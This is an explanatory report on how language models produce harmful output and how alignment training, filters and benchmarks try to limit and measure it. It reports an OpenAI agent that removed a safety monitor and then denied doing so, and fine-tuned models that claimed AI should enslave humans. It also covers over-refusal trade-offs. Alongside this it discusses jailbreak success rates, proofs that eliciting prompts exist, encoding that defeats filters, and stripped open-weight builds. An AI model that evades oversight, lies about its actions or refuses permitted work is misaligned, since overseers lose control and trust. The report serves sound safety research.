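# Harmful and unethical output from large language models: what alignment training prevents, what deployed models still produce, and how the harm is measured

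## What counts as harmful output, and what alignment training does

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chatbots, writing tools and agents that act on a user's behalf. They also train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraudulent letter. Deployed models still sometimes produce what their developers forbid, and they sometimes give dangerous advice to people who asked an innocent question. Public debate tends to confuse how often this happens with how much damage it causes. The term "harmful output" adds to the confusion because it covers at least three different things.

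### Three kinds of harmful output

The kind of harmful output that gets the most attention is content that a user asks for and the developer's rules prohibit, such as weapons instructions, a scam email, abuse aimed at a religious group, or sexual content involving minors. A response that declines the request is called a refusal. A response that supplies the content is called compliance, which in this field means compliance with the user, not with the safety rules. In hedged compliance, the response opens with a warning or an apology and then supplies the content anyway, which makes refusals and compliance hard to count.

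Harmful advice is a different problem because the user means no harm. For example, someone asks about a medicine and the model gives the wrong dose. OpenAI (2025) used this example in the October 2025 version of its published rules for model behaviour to illustrate what it called an execution error. Training a model to refuse does little to prevent such errors because the request is reasonable, and refusing to answer might leave the person worse off.

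Models can also produce harmful output that nobody asked for. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries, describes researchers who fine-tuned finished models, meaning that they trained them further on chosen data, to write insecure computer code. The models then gave malicious advice in response to prompts on unrelated topics. Agents can cause unrequested harm through their actions as well as their words. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

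### Where one developer draws the lines

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does.

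The Spec also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Constantin notes that most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old. He found the "red lines" unchanged (no help with mass-casualty weapons, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance, among others) and judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

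One change to the Spec does matter for sorting harms. The old version listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new version lists manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A wrong dose and a removed safety monitor now seem to belong under the same heading, failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept goals and errors separate, which seems right for measurement because a test made of medical questions can catch a wrong dose but not the removal of a safety monitor.

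OpenAI's October 2025 version describes three classes of content. The first consists only of sexual content involving minors, which the model may never produce, even when the user only wants existing text translated. The second, restricted content, includes detailed instructions for dangerous or illicit acts and private information about people. The model may translate or summarise such material if the user has pasted it in, but it may not add to it, even if the user claims to be doing legitimate research. The third includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce in suitable contexts, such as medicine, history or art.

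A user's stated purpose can change how a model should respond, even when the information requested is the same. The model should list shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who wants to watch for them, but refuse a person who wants to get away with shoplifting. It should calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" as a geometry problem, but refuse the same calculation if the user announces a plan to build one. OpenAI reasoned that helping after such an announcement amounts to endorsing the plan. It conceded that this is "not ideal", because a thief can pose as a shopkeeper, and left that problem to account enforcement. Because the stated purpose matters, a grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful, often cannot judge from the response alone.

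Reasonable people will disagree with some of these rules, including those that affect humour. Under the 2025 rules, the model should roast a short, balding professor who asks for it, and should refuse to write taunts about a schoolmate being gay. Most people would accept both. But the rule against demeaning protected groups allows only critical, analytical or educational treatment. Satire often gives hateful remarks to a character the audience is supposed to despise, and it is not obvious whether the rule permits this.

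The model may describe methamphetamine, its dangers and its legal status, but it must not give a recipe in any context. I doubt many readers object to that. The harder case is someone who is going to take a drug regardless and asks how to make it less dangerous. A public health worker would probably want the model to answer, while someone else would say the answer facilitates drug use. Science that can be used for good or harm raises a similar difficulty. The model may give neutral facts but not step-by-step detail, so a biologist with a sound reason for wanting the detail gets the same refusal as someone planning to poison people. OpenAI said it was still looking for the right balance.

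"Unethical output" has no agreed meaning. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should simply write it, and a response that opens with ethical questions is a violation. Many doctors would judge the two responses the opposite way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence will not settle such cases, because they depend on values. Any published compliance rate is therefore relative to a particular set of rules. So is any rate of over-refusal, which is refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The 2025 Spec gives the example of a model that won't explain the legal form of insider trading.

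### From text prediction to refusals

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first stage does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. In this stage, called text-prediction training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to make the correct continuation more probable. The text includes both chemistry lectures and racist rants, and the model learns to continue either one because the objective rewards only accurate prediction. Developers can remove some harmful material beforehand, but they cannot be sure of removing all of it from such a large collection.

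Alignment training is the training after pretraining that teaches the model to follow instructions and its developer's rules. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example conversations where a user asks and an assistant answers well. Without this step, the model might respond to a question by writing more questions. In some of the examples the assistant declines, so the model also learns to refuse.

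Developers next train the model on preferences. People rate the model's answers, or pick the better of two, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its mathematics limits what it can achieve. In a cheaper variant, another model rates the answers using written principles. Bengio and colleagues point out that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. I think this matters most for harmful advice, because a rater who can't tell a safe dose from an unsafe one will tend to reward whichever answer sounds more confident. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks and train the model to resist them.

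The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of the improvement in AI capabilities to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. So while a model is learning to refuse harmful requests, it is also becoming more useful to everyone, including the people it should refuse.

OpenAI admitted in October 2025, March 2026 and October 2026 that its models do not fully follow the Spec. Its March post gave four reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the rules. It can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them. It can never cover every situation that arises in real use. And a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. Better scheduling might fix the first problem, but the last two seem to be permanent features of learning from examples.

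Partly for that reason, developers don't rely on the model alone. The term "guardrails" covers everything that keeps harmful output from users, and refusal training is only one layer. Another layer is filters, which are separate programs that check the user's input before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Providers also monitor accounts by logging use and looking for suspicious patterns, and they can suspend customers. Monitoring can catch misuse that the model can't detect. For example, a polite email asking for payment may be an invoice or a scam, depending on who sends it and to how many people. OpenAI treated spam and scams mainly as a problem for monitoring.

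In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened these outer layers for new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next may cover. In figures that developers reported in 2025, skilled and determined attackers still got past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. That figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would succeed.

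### What survives a download

A developer can use all of these layers only if it keeps control of the model. People use a closed model through the provider's service, where the provider can filter, monitor and withdraw access. An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter.

Account monitoring stops working once someone downloads the weights, because the developer no longer sees how the model is used. Filters can be shipped with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, shipping them still has some value, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other companies can build them into products. Refusal training is in the weights themselves, so an unmodified model still refuses much as it did before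 the download, but further training can remove the refusals quickly and cheaply.

Removing harmful text before text-prediction training is the safeguard that holds up best. A model can't be persuaded or trained to reveal material it never learned unless someone teaches it that material afresh. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that such filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. Bengio and colleagues report that it seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against offensive text, which makes sense because insults require little specialist knowledge. Once a model has been released for download, the developer can halt further downloads but cannot recall existing copies.

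### The harm chain

None of this yet says how much harm results. A model might comply with a tenth of harmful requests and do almost no damage, or with one in a thousand and do a lot. To keep the pieces apart it helps to multiply them out:

expected harm = requests × share that are harmful × compliance rate × usefulness of the output × severity

This report calls this product the harm chain. It is a bookkeeping device, not an established formula. Usefulness is the chance that a compliant response leads to harm that would not have happened if the person had only the other tools they already had. It is closely related to what researchers call uplift. Severity is the average damage when such harm occurs. The table uses invented values for one month of attempted fraud with an imaginary chatbot.

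| Factor | Invented value | Running result | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 million | 100 million requests | Usage records |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 harmful requests | Usage records, developers' misuse reports |
| Compliance rate | 5% | 500 compliant responses | Benchmarks; for open-weight models, tests with guardrails removed |
| Usefulness | 1 in 50 | 10 additional frauds | Trials with people |
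| Severity | $3,000 each | $30,000 | Case reports, lawsuits, incident counts |

If the guardrails were removed and the compliance rate reached 100%, the total would rise twentyfold, to $600,000. But if a search engine would have served the fraudsters just as well, usefulness would be zero, and so would the added harm, at any compliance rate.

In a second invented case, 10 of the same 100 million requests seek serious help with a weapon, and the model complies with 1% of them. Each compliant response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $10 billion in damage that would not otherwise have happened. The expected harm is $1 million, over thirty times the fraud figure, even though the model almost always refuses these requests. I would therefore distrust any single compliance rate averaged over all types of request. The estimate also depends heavily on usefulness and severity, which are the hardest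 factors to measure when the harm is rare.

The multiplication hides the fact that the factors are not independent. People who know how to get a model to comply may be those who need its help least, or those with unusually serious plans. It also hides the fact that a refused user can ask again. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time, so the success rate per request can make a model look much safer than the rate per determined person does.

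Case reports start with a documented harm, such as a death or fraud. They show that such harm can happen and how bad it was, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many conversations took place. Providers can see conversations in their usage records, but they rarely learn what the person did next.

For harmful advice, the factors in the chain measure different things. The relevant share covers questions where a bad answer could hurt someone, the compliance rate becomes the rate of dangerous answers, and usefulness becomes the chance that the person acts on the answer and would not have been misled anyway. For harmful output that nobody asked for, any request might trigger it, so the relevant share is close to one and the result depends almost entirely on how rare the behaviour is.

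## Theory: why training lowers the chance of harmful output but does not remove it

A language model assigns some probability to every possible response, and alignment training changes those probabilities. For preference training, the stage in which a model learns from people's ratings, we can calculate the best possible result mathematically. Even that result makes harmful responses rarer only by a finite factor, so they remain possible.

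### What preference training aims for

Developers first build a reward model, a program that scores responses according to what people seem to prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started, because too much drift damages its general abilities. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the standard form of this goal:

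choose π to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y is a response. The starting model gives that response the probability π₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it π(y | x). The reward is r(x, y), and E means the average over the trained model's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π₀) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

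The solution takes a few lines of algebra. For any one prompt, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the goal turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and KL is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*.

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the ideal trained model can still produce everything the starting model could. Z(x) cancels in the ratio of a harmful response's probability to that of a refusal of the same request, so training divides this ratio by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the refusal's reward minus the harmful response's reward. With a gap of 10 and β = 1, that factor is about 22,000. A starting model that complied with half of all harmful requests would comply with about 1 in 22,000 after training, and one that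 complied with 90% would comply with about 1 in 2,400.

| Reward gap in favour of refusing | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | odds fall 148-fold | odds fall 22,026-fold | odds fall 485 million-fold |
| 3 | odds fall 4.5-fold | odds fall 20-fold | odds fall 403-fold |
| −1 (the reward model prefers the harmful response) | odds rise 1.6-fold | odds rise 2.7-fold | odds rise 7.4-fold |

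The compliance rate never reaches zero, but it can become very small. In the invented fraud example, a rate of 1 in 22,000 would cut the 500 compliant responses a month to roughly one every two months. Reducing compliance from 50% to 5% takes a reward gap of only about 3 at β = 1. A real model with a 5% rate probably has a large gap on most requests and a small or reversed one on a few. Those few would account for far more of the compliant responses than the small probability the formula leaves on all the others.

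Real training also falls short of the ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three common training methods on a safety task, using a seven-billion-parameter model. All three achieved substantially less reward than the formula allows for the same amount of drift. A different method, which generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. But at the largest amount of drift, it needed almost 10,000 responses per question, which is too many for ordinary use.

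### When the reward is wrong

Lowering β far enough makes harmful responses practically vanish, but it also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, as the last row of the table shows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage depends on the exponential of the error divided by β. If a reward model overrates a confident but wrong medical dose by 3 points, that error alone multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 400 at β = 0.5.

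Averaging several reward models removes mistakes they make independently, but not mistakes they share. Reward models often share mistakes because developers tend to build them from the same starting model. The usual training data also records which of two responses a rater thought was better, but not how much better. A response that hedges but still complies with a harmful request can benefit from this, because raters may prefer it to one that complies without apology, even though both are unacceptable.

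### Helpfulness against refusal

Developers want the reward to favour helpful answers as well as safe ones, but these goals conflict when a request is harmful. Suppose a refusal earns 10 points for safety and none for helpfulness, while a harmful answer earns none for safety and 7 for being clear and complete. Counting helpfulness then shrinks the gap in reward from 10 to 3, and the protection at β = 1 falls from 22,000-fold to 20-fold.

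This conflict appears in the data that researchers use. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a language model to judge the safety of each response in two public collections of paired responses, each with more than 40,000 pairs. In the first collection, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because raters had only marked the less harmful of two bad answers. In the second, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because raters had often rejected them for being unhelpful. A developer who treated "preferred" as "safe" would reward a good deal of harmful text.

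Putting more weight on safety can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found this pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Existing methods for making these models safer either had little effect or reduced harmful compliance while increasing over-refusal. Reasoning itself involved a similar trade-off. Compared with answering immediately, it left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, and none of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

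It's less clear that making a model safer must make it less useful. Kumar and colleagues cleaned their data and trained three models on it in stages, from easy examples to hard ones. The rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of request was on average 13.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on the same data, and the models almost never refused harmless requests. They had only eight or nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise concludes that the evidence justifies measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

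### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The formula describes whole responses, but a model writes them one word fragment at a time, so the formula doesn't show where in a response training makes its changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that these changes are concentrated at the very beginning. They compared two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, before and after alignment training, using 330 harmful instructions. After training, more than 96% of each model's responses opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

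The versions without alignment training gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the instructions. The researchers then made these models begin their responses with a refusal phrase, and the most effective phrase cut the harmful share to 2% and 1%. The models had not been trained to refuse, but they had been trained on enough text to predict what usually follows an apology. Alignment training can therefore look successful even if it teaches a model little more than how to begin a response. Qi and colleagues compared models with and without alignment training at each position in a harmful answer, and found a large difference for the first few word fragments and a small one afterwards. So if a response gets past its opening without refusing, the training does little to prevent harm in the rest of it.

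Training encourages this shortcut in two ways. People who write example conversations don't naturally write ones in which the assistant starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses to continue. When a model learns from scores on its own responses, it soon opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes what it would have written after a different opening.

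*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason. Each word of a training example changes the model's parameters in proportion to how badly the model predicted it. Once a refusal has begun, even an untrained model predicts the rest fairly well, so the later words change it little. The proof assumes that the model comes to assign each next word fragment a probability close to 1. In two Llama models, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the opening but settled around 0.5, which supports a weaker version of the claim. An earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), argues that all the main training methods concentrate learning in the opening words in this way, because they all add up losses word by word.

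Several groups have tried to make refusal training work deeper into a response, beyond its opening words. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then return to a refusal, which made it better at resisting several common kinds of misuse. Kumar's staged training also suppressed unsafe text beyond the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm get stronger as a harmful response continues, and uses those signs to stop the response partway. Lyu and colleagues found that a model could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, so they doubt that depth alone is enough and propose training models to recover at any point.

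A model that reasons before it answers has room to reconsider, but Ri and colleagues found that much of the apparent deliberation in four open-weight reasoning models had no effect on the answer. A simple statistical classifier could predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first word fragment of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. An early decision isn't always a bad one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Consistent with this, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that a model could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after the parts most important for reasoning were disabled.

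*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current alignment training as shallow, and proposed making the model explicitly assess the request before it replies. *EvalSafetyGap* accepts that the evidence fits this account in selected models, but not that safety as a whole is just an added layer. That caution seems right, since most of the detailed measurements come from open-weight models with 20 billion parameters or fewer and don't establish how the largest closed models behave.

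### A theorem about prompts

If training can't bring the probability of bad behaviour to zero, a developer might hope that a small enough probability is safe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, it isn't. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

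P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the bad component's share of the model before any prompt. The theorem requires α to be above zero, and it stays above zero after preference training if the starting model had any bad component. The theorem also makes two stronger assumptions. The first uses a behaviour score, which rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever text comes before. The second is that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that in text typical of P₋, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by an average of more than a fixed amount d on a logarithmic scale.

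Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

(1 / d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The logarithm makes this a discouraging result. With d = 5, ε = 0.1 and α at one in a million, the bound is about four sentences. Making the bad component another million times rarer adds fewer than three. Choosing the best of 10,000 responses, the expensive method that came closest to the ideal optimum, adds fewer than two.

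Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and its behaviour deteriorated after roughly the predicted number of sentences. But nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they substituted a second model fine-tuned to behave badly. They tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The theorem covers only the next sentence, and a single hostile sentence is much easier to produce than a long set of correct technical instructions. The proof also shows that a prompt producing the bad behaviour exists, but not how often ordinary users would write one, and it doesn't account for filters or account monitoring.

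They estimated that d was about five times higher in the model with alignment training than in the one without. They conjectured that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

### Theorems about filters

Training can't guarantee harmless output, and *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that no filter that judges meaning can either. Its first argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter that had to block every harmful program would face this task. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but experience with virus detection shows that the practical problem is hard too.

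Their second argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule a user gives it, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original. Without information about which codes the user can read, a filter must then permit everything or forbid everything, because any text might be a coded version of any other. The logic holds, but the standard is extreme, since even a shopping list becomes suspect if somebody might have a code that turns it into instructions for a poison. In 2023 models often made mistakes when following complicated rules, which weakened the first assumption. They have since become much better at it, particularly when they can run programs.

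*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion using cryptography. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a known, long time to solve, however many computers work on them. Under that assumption, it proves that one can construct a model, and harmful prompts for it, such that any filter much faster than the model will fail to tell those prompts from innocent ones, because it lacks the time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve. This is a practical problem for providers, who want filters to use less computation than the models they protect.

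A second theorem covers output filters. For any model, there is a counterpart model and a standard of harm under which no efficient filter can separate the counterpart's harmful responses from the original's harmless ones. This holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. As a more practical example of harm that is hard to see in a text, Ball and colleagues describe a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

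Both theorems establish that such models can exist, but they don't show that deployed models resemble them, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may behave in a contrived way. The results also concern filters that have no access to a model's internal workings, whereas a provider can inspect those of its own model and train it further. Both papers leave open that a filter could stop 99% of harmful responses in practice, and rule out only a proof that it will stop all of them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

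### Harmful output after narrow training

The optimum at the start of this account handles each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one kind of request can change its responses to others. The insecure-code experiment mentioned earlier is an example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also graded the responses, scoring each for harm and discarding incoherent ones.

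The original model never gave misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband have him killed, though nobody had asked for anything harmful. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. Since the researchers chose the questions, these rates don't predict how often the model would give such answers in ordinary use.

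In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. The effect doesn't require code, since GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers after they trained it on 14,927 sequences containing many numbers with negative associations, such as 666. It did so most often when the questions resembled the training data in format. The effect also appeared in a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that had no alignment training, so that training can't be the only cause.

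One explanation is that a model represents many kinds of bad behaviour with the same internal features. Training it to write insecure code would strengthen those features, which would then affect its answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues cite work that identified one such feature, a "toxic persona". The same work found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that a little further training on harmless examples reduced it.

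Later studies give this account some support. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty, in a direction taken from the original model, lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%, so a shared feature may explain part of the damage but perhaps not all of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which would help explain why the damage varies so much between questions.

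Much of the evidence comes from models trained on data that other language models wrote, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict harm in practical situations. But companies routinely fine-tune models for narrow tasks, and they could easily miss this problem, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests even though they gave malicious advice in response to innocent questions.

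## Benchmark tests of refusal and compliance

The theory does not determine whether a model complies with one harmful request in three or one in a million. To measure the rate, researchers send models a fixed set of harmful requests and count the compliant responses. The requests and scoring rules make up a benchmark. Compliance rates published in 2026 range from about 1% to 100%. Models differ a great deal, but how researchers design a test can also change the result substantially.

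### How a test is built

A benchmark starts with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm it covers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve categories, from indiscriminate weapons to defamation. The designers then write prompts for each category. MLCommons has more than 24,000 in each language and keeps half of them private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. Some researchers use software to write the prompts. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a commercial tool called Aymara AI to generate 25 prompts for each of ten policies.

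A score based on fewer prompts is less precise. If a model passes 20 of 25 prompts on hate speech, its pass rate over many more similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. A ten-point gap between two models on a topic with so few prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Researchers also need a rule for sampling responses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected one response per prompt at temperature zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next word fragment. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it misses improbable harmful responses that remain after alignment training. Suppose that, under ordinary settings, a model complies with each of 100 harmful requests 5% of the time. A test at temperature zero might find no compliance, but if a thousand users each made one of those requests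 under ordinary settings, about 50 would get harmful answers.

A grader then labels each response, and the researchers turn the labels into a score. If they take a simple average, a tasteless joke counts as much as a working weapon design.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note to get Friday off work. The model warns that forging one could get the user fired and suggests talking to the manager, but then adds that a real note usually gives the date of the visit and the number of days the patient should rest. Benchmarks define failure in at least three ways, and this response counts as a failure under some definitions but not others.

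| What counts as a failure | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anything short of a refusal | Fail | The model warns the user but never declines |
| Harmful content | Probably fail | The response describes what a forged note should contain |
| Accurate and usable content | Pass | The details are correct, but anyone who has seen a doctor's note knows them |

The last definition comes closest to measuring harm. It is also the hardest to apply, because the grader has to know whether a technical answer is right and what the user could have found elsewhere. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, moved in this direction by scoring how specific and convincing a response was, because attacks that got past a model's refusals often produced useless answers. For FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark on national security and public safety, experts wrote four to seven grading questions for each of 500 harmful prompts. These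 questions give the grader much more specific guidance than a general instruction to look for harm.

### How far to trust the grader

The cheapest grader is a program that searches responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot". AdvBench, an early set of 520 harmful requests, uses this method. It suits models that refuse in their first few words, as many do, but it could count "I cannot recommend this, but here is how" as a refusal even though the model complied.

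Most newer benchmarks use a language model to grade responses, and changing that model can change the score. The original HarmBench, a widely used test from 2024, applied 16 attack methods to its harmful requests and used its own classifier to judge the responses. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models that received the same requests without those attacks and were judged by a different classifier. Two scores labelled "HarmBench" may therefore not be comparable.

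Researchers can check a grader by having people label some of the same responses, but these checks are sometimes small. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* and read 45 of the more than 19,000 responses. They describe their judgments as qualitatively consistent with the automated scores but give no agreement rate. Even if they agreed with the grader on all 45, the grader could still be wrong about 6% of the time. Contreras used a sounder design, checking the Aymara grader against human labels on a subset chosen to represent the different categories.

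Grader errors matter most for the safest models. AILuminate gives its top grade only to systems with violating responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 of the 12,000 in the official test. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses would report about 120 violations for a model that produced none. The same error rate would hardly change the result for a model that complies half the time.

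### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published pilot results from its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse, although FORTRESS already included terrorism among its subjects. Adam Hadley directs both the organisation and the benchmark, so he oversaw the method behind the findings he presents. The organisation offers to help developers build its taxonomy into their own testing, which gives it an interest in the results.

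The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the models. The organisation lists 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (its press release says 151) and tested 26 of them. It graded nearly 2,500 responses, all to text prompts in English. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt. Each request came with one of three stated intents: a wish to cause harm, no particular purpose, or research.

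The models refused fully in 57% of responses and complied with hedges in another 15%. About a third of all responses gave help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack that an ordinary web search would not return. The failure rate is therefore 43% if anything short of a full refusal counts as a failure, and about 33% if only such help counts.

The two stripped builds complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which makes the averages look worse. Even without them, the results would be poor for questions this direct. The share of responses giving real help would fall from a third to about 28%, and full refusals would rise to about 61%, assuming that each model gave about the same number of responses and that every compliant response from the stripped builds counted as real help.

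Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason for a request was research instead of an explicit wish to do harm. This is the pilot's most convincing finding because the technical content of the requests stayed the same. Some of the increase may be appropriate. OpenAI's rules forbid giving detailed weapons instructions even to someone who claims to be a researcher, but a journalist may have a legitimate need for advice on avoiding surveillance.

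Refusal rates varied widely by topic. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid detection), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Hadley concludes that developers built guardrails around the questions they expected. The evidence on any single topic is thin, though. The 2,500 responses cover 27 models and 26 misuse types, an average of between three and four per model and type, or roughly one for each stated intent, so a topic's figure may depend on the wording of a few prompts.

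To judge what the models added beyond a search engine, the organisation had a software agent run equivalent web searches for each prompt. It gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time and graded the difference. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it also assessed the accuracy of the responses. On those subjects, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one response that went beyond the public information, and nine gave accurate, actionable detail.

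This comparison is better than assuming that every compliant response helps, but it depends on how well the agent searches. If the agent misses a specialist forum or a library book, the model looks more useful than it is. The number of models that beat the search results at least once also depends on how many prompts they received. A model that beats them 2% of the time has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts and 87% in 100. The method also compares only texts. Finding out whether someone would succeed with the model's answer and fail with the search results requires a trial with people.

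Hadley argues that small pieces of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange, so looking for one decisive disclosure is the wrong approach. That may well be true, but a test with one question and one answer can't measure this cumulative effect. Tech Against Terrorism also calls its figures a conservative floor. This seems fair for a determined user, who can try again, but compliance is only one of the factors that determine harm.

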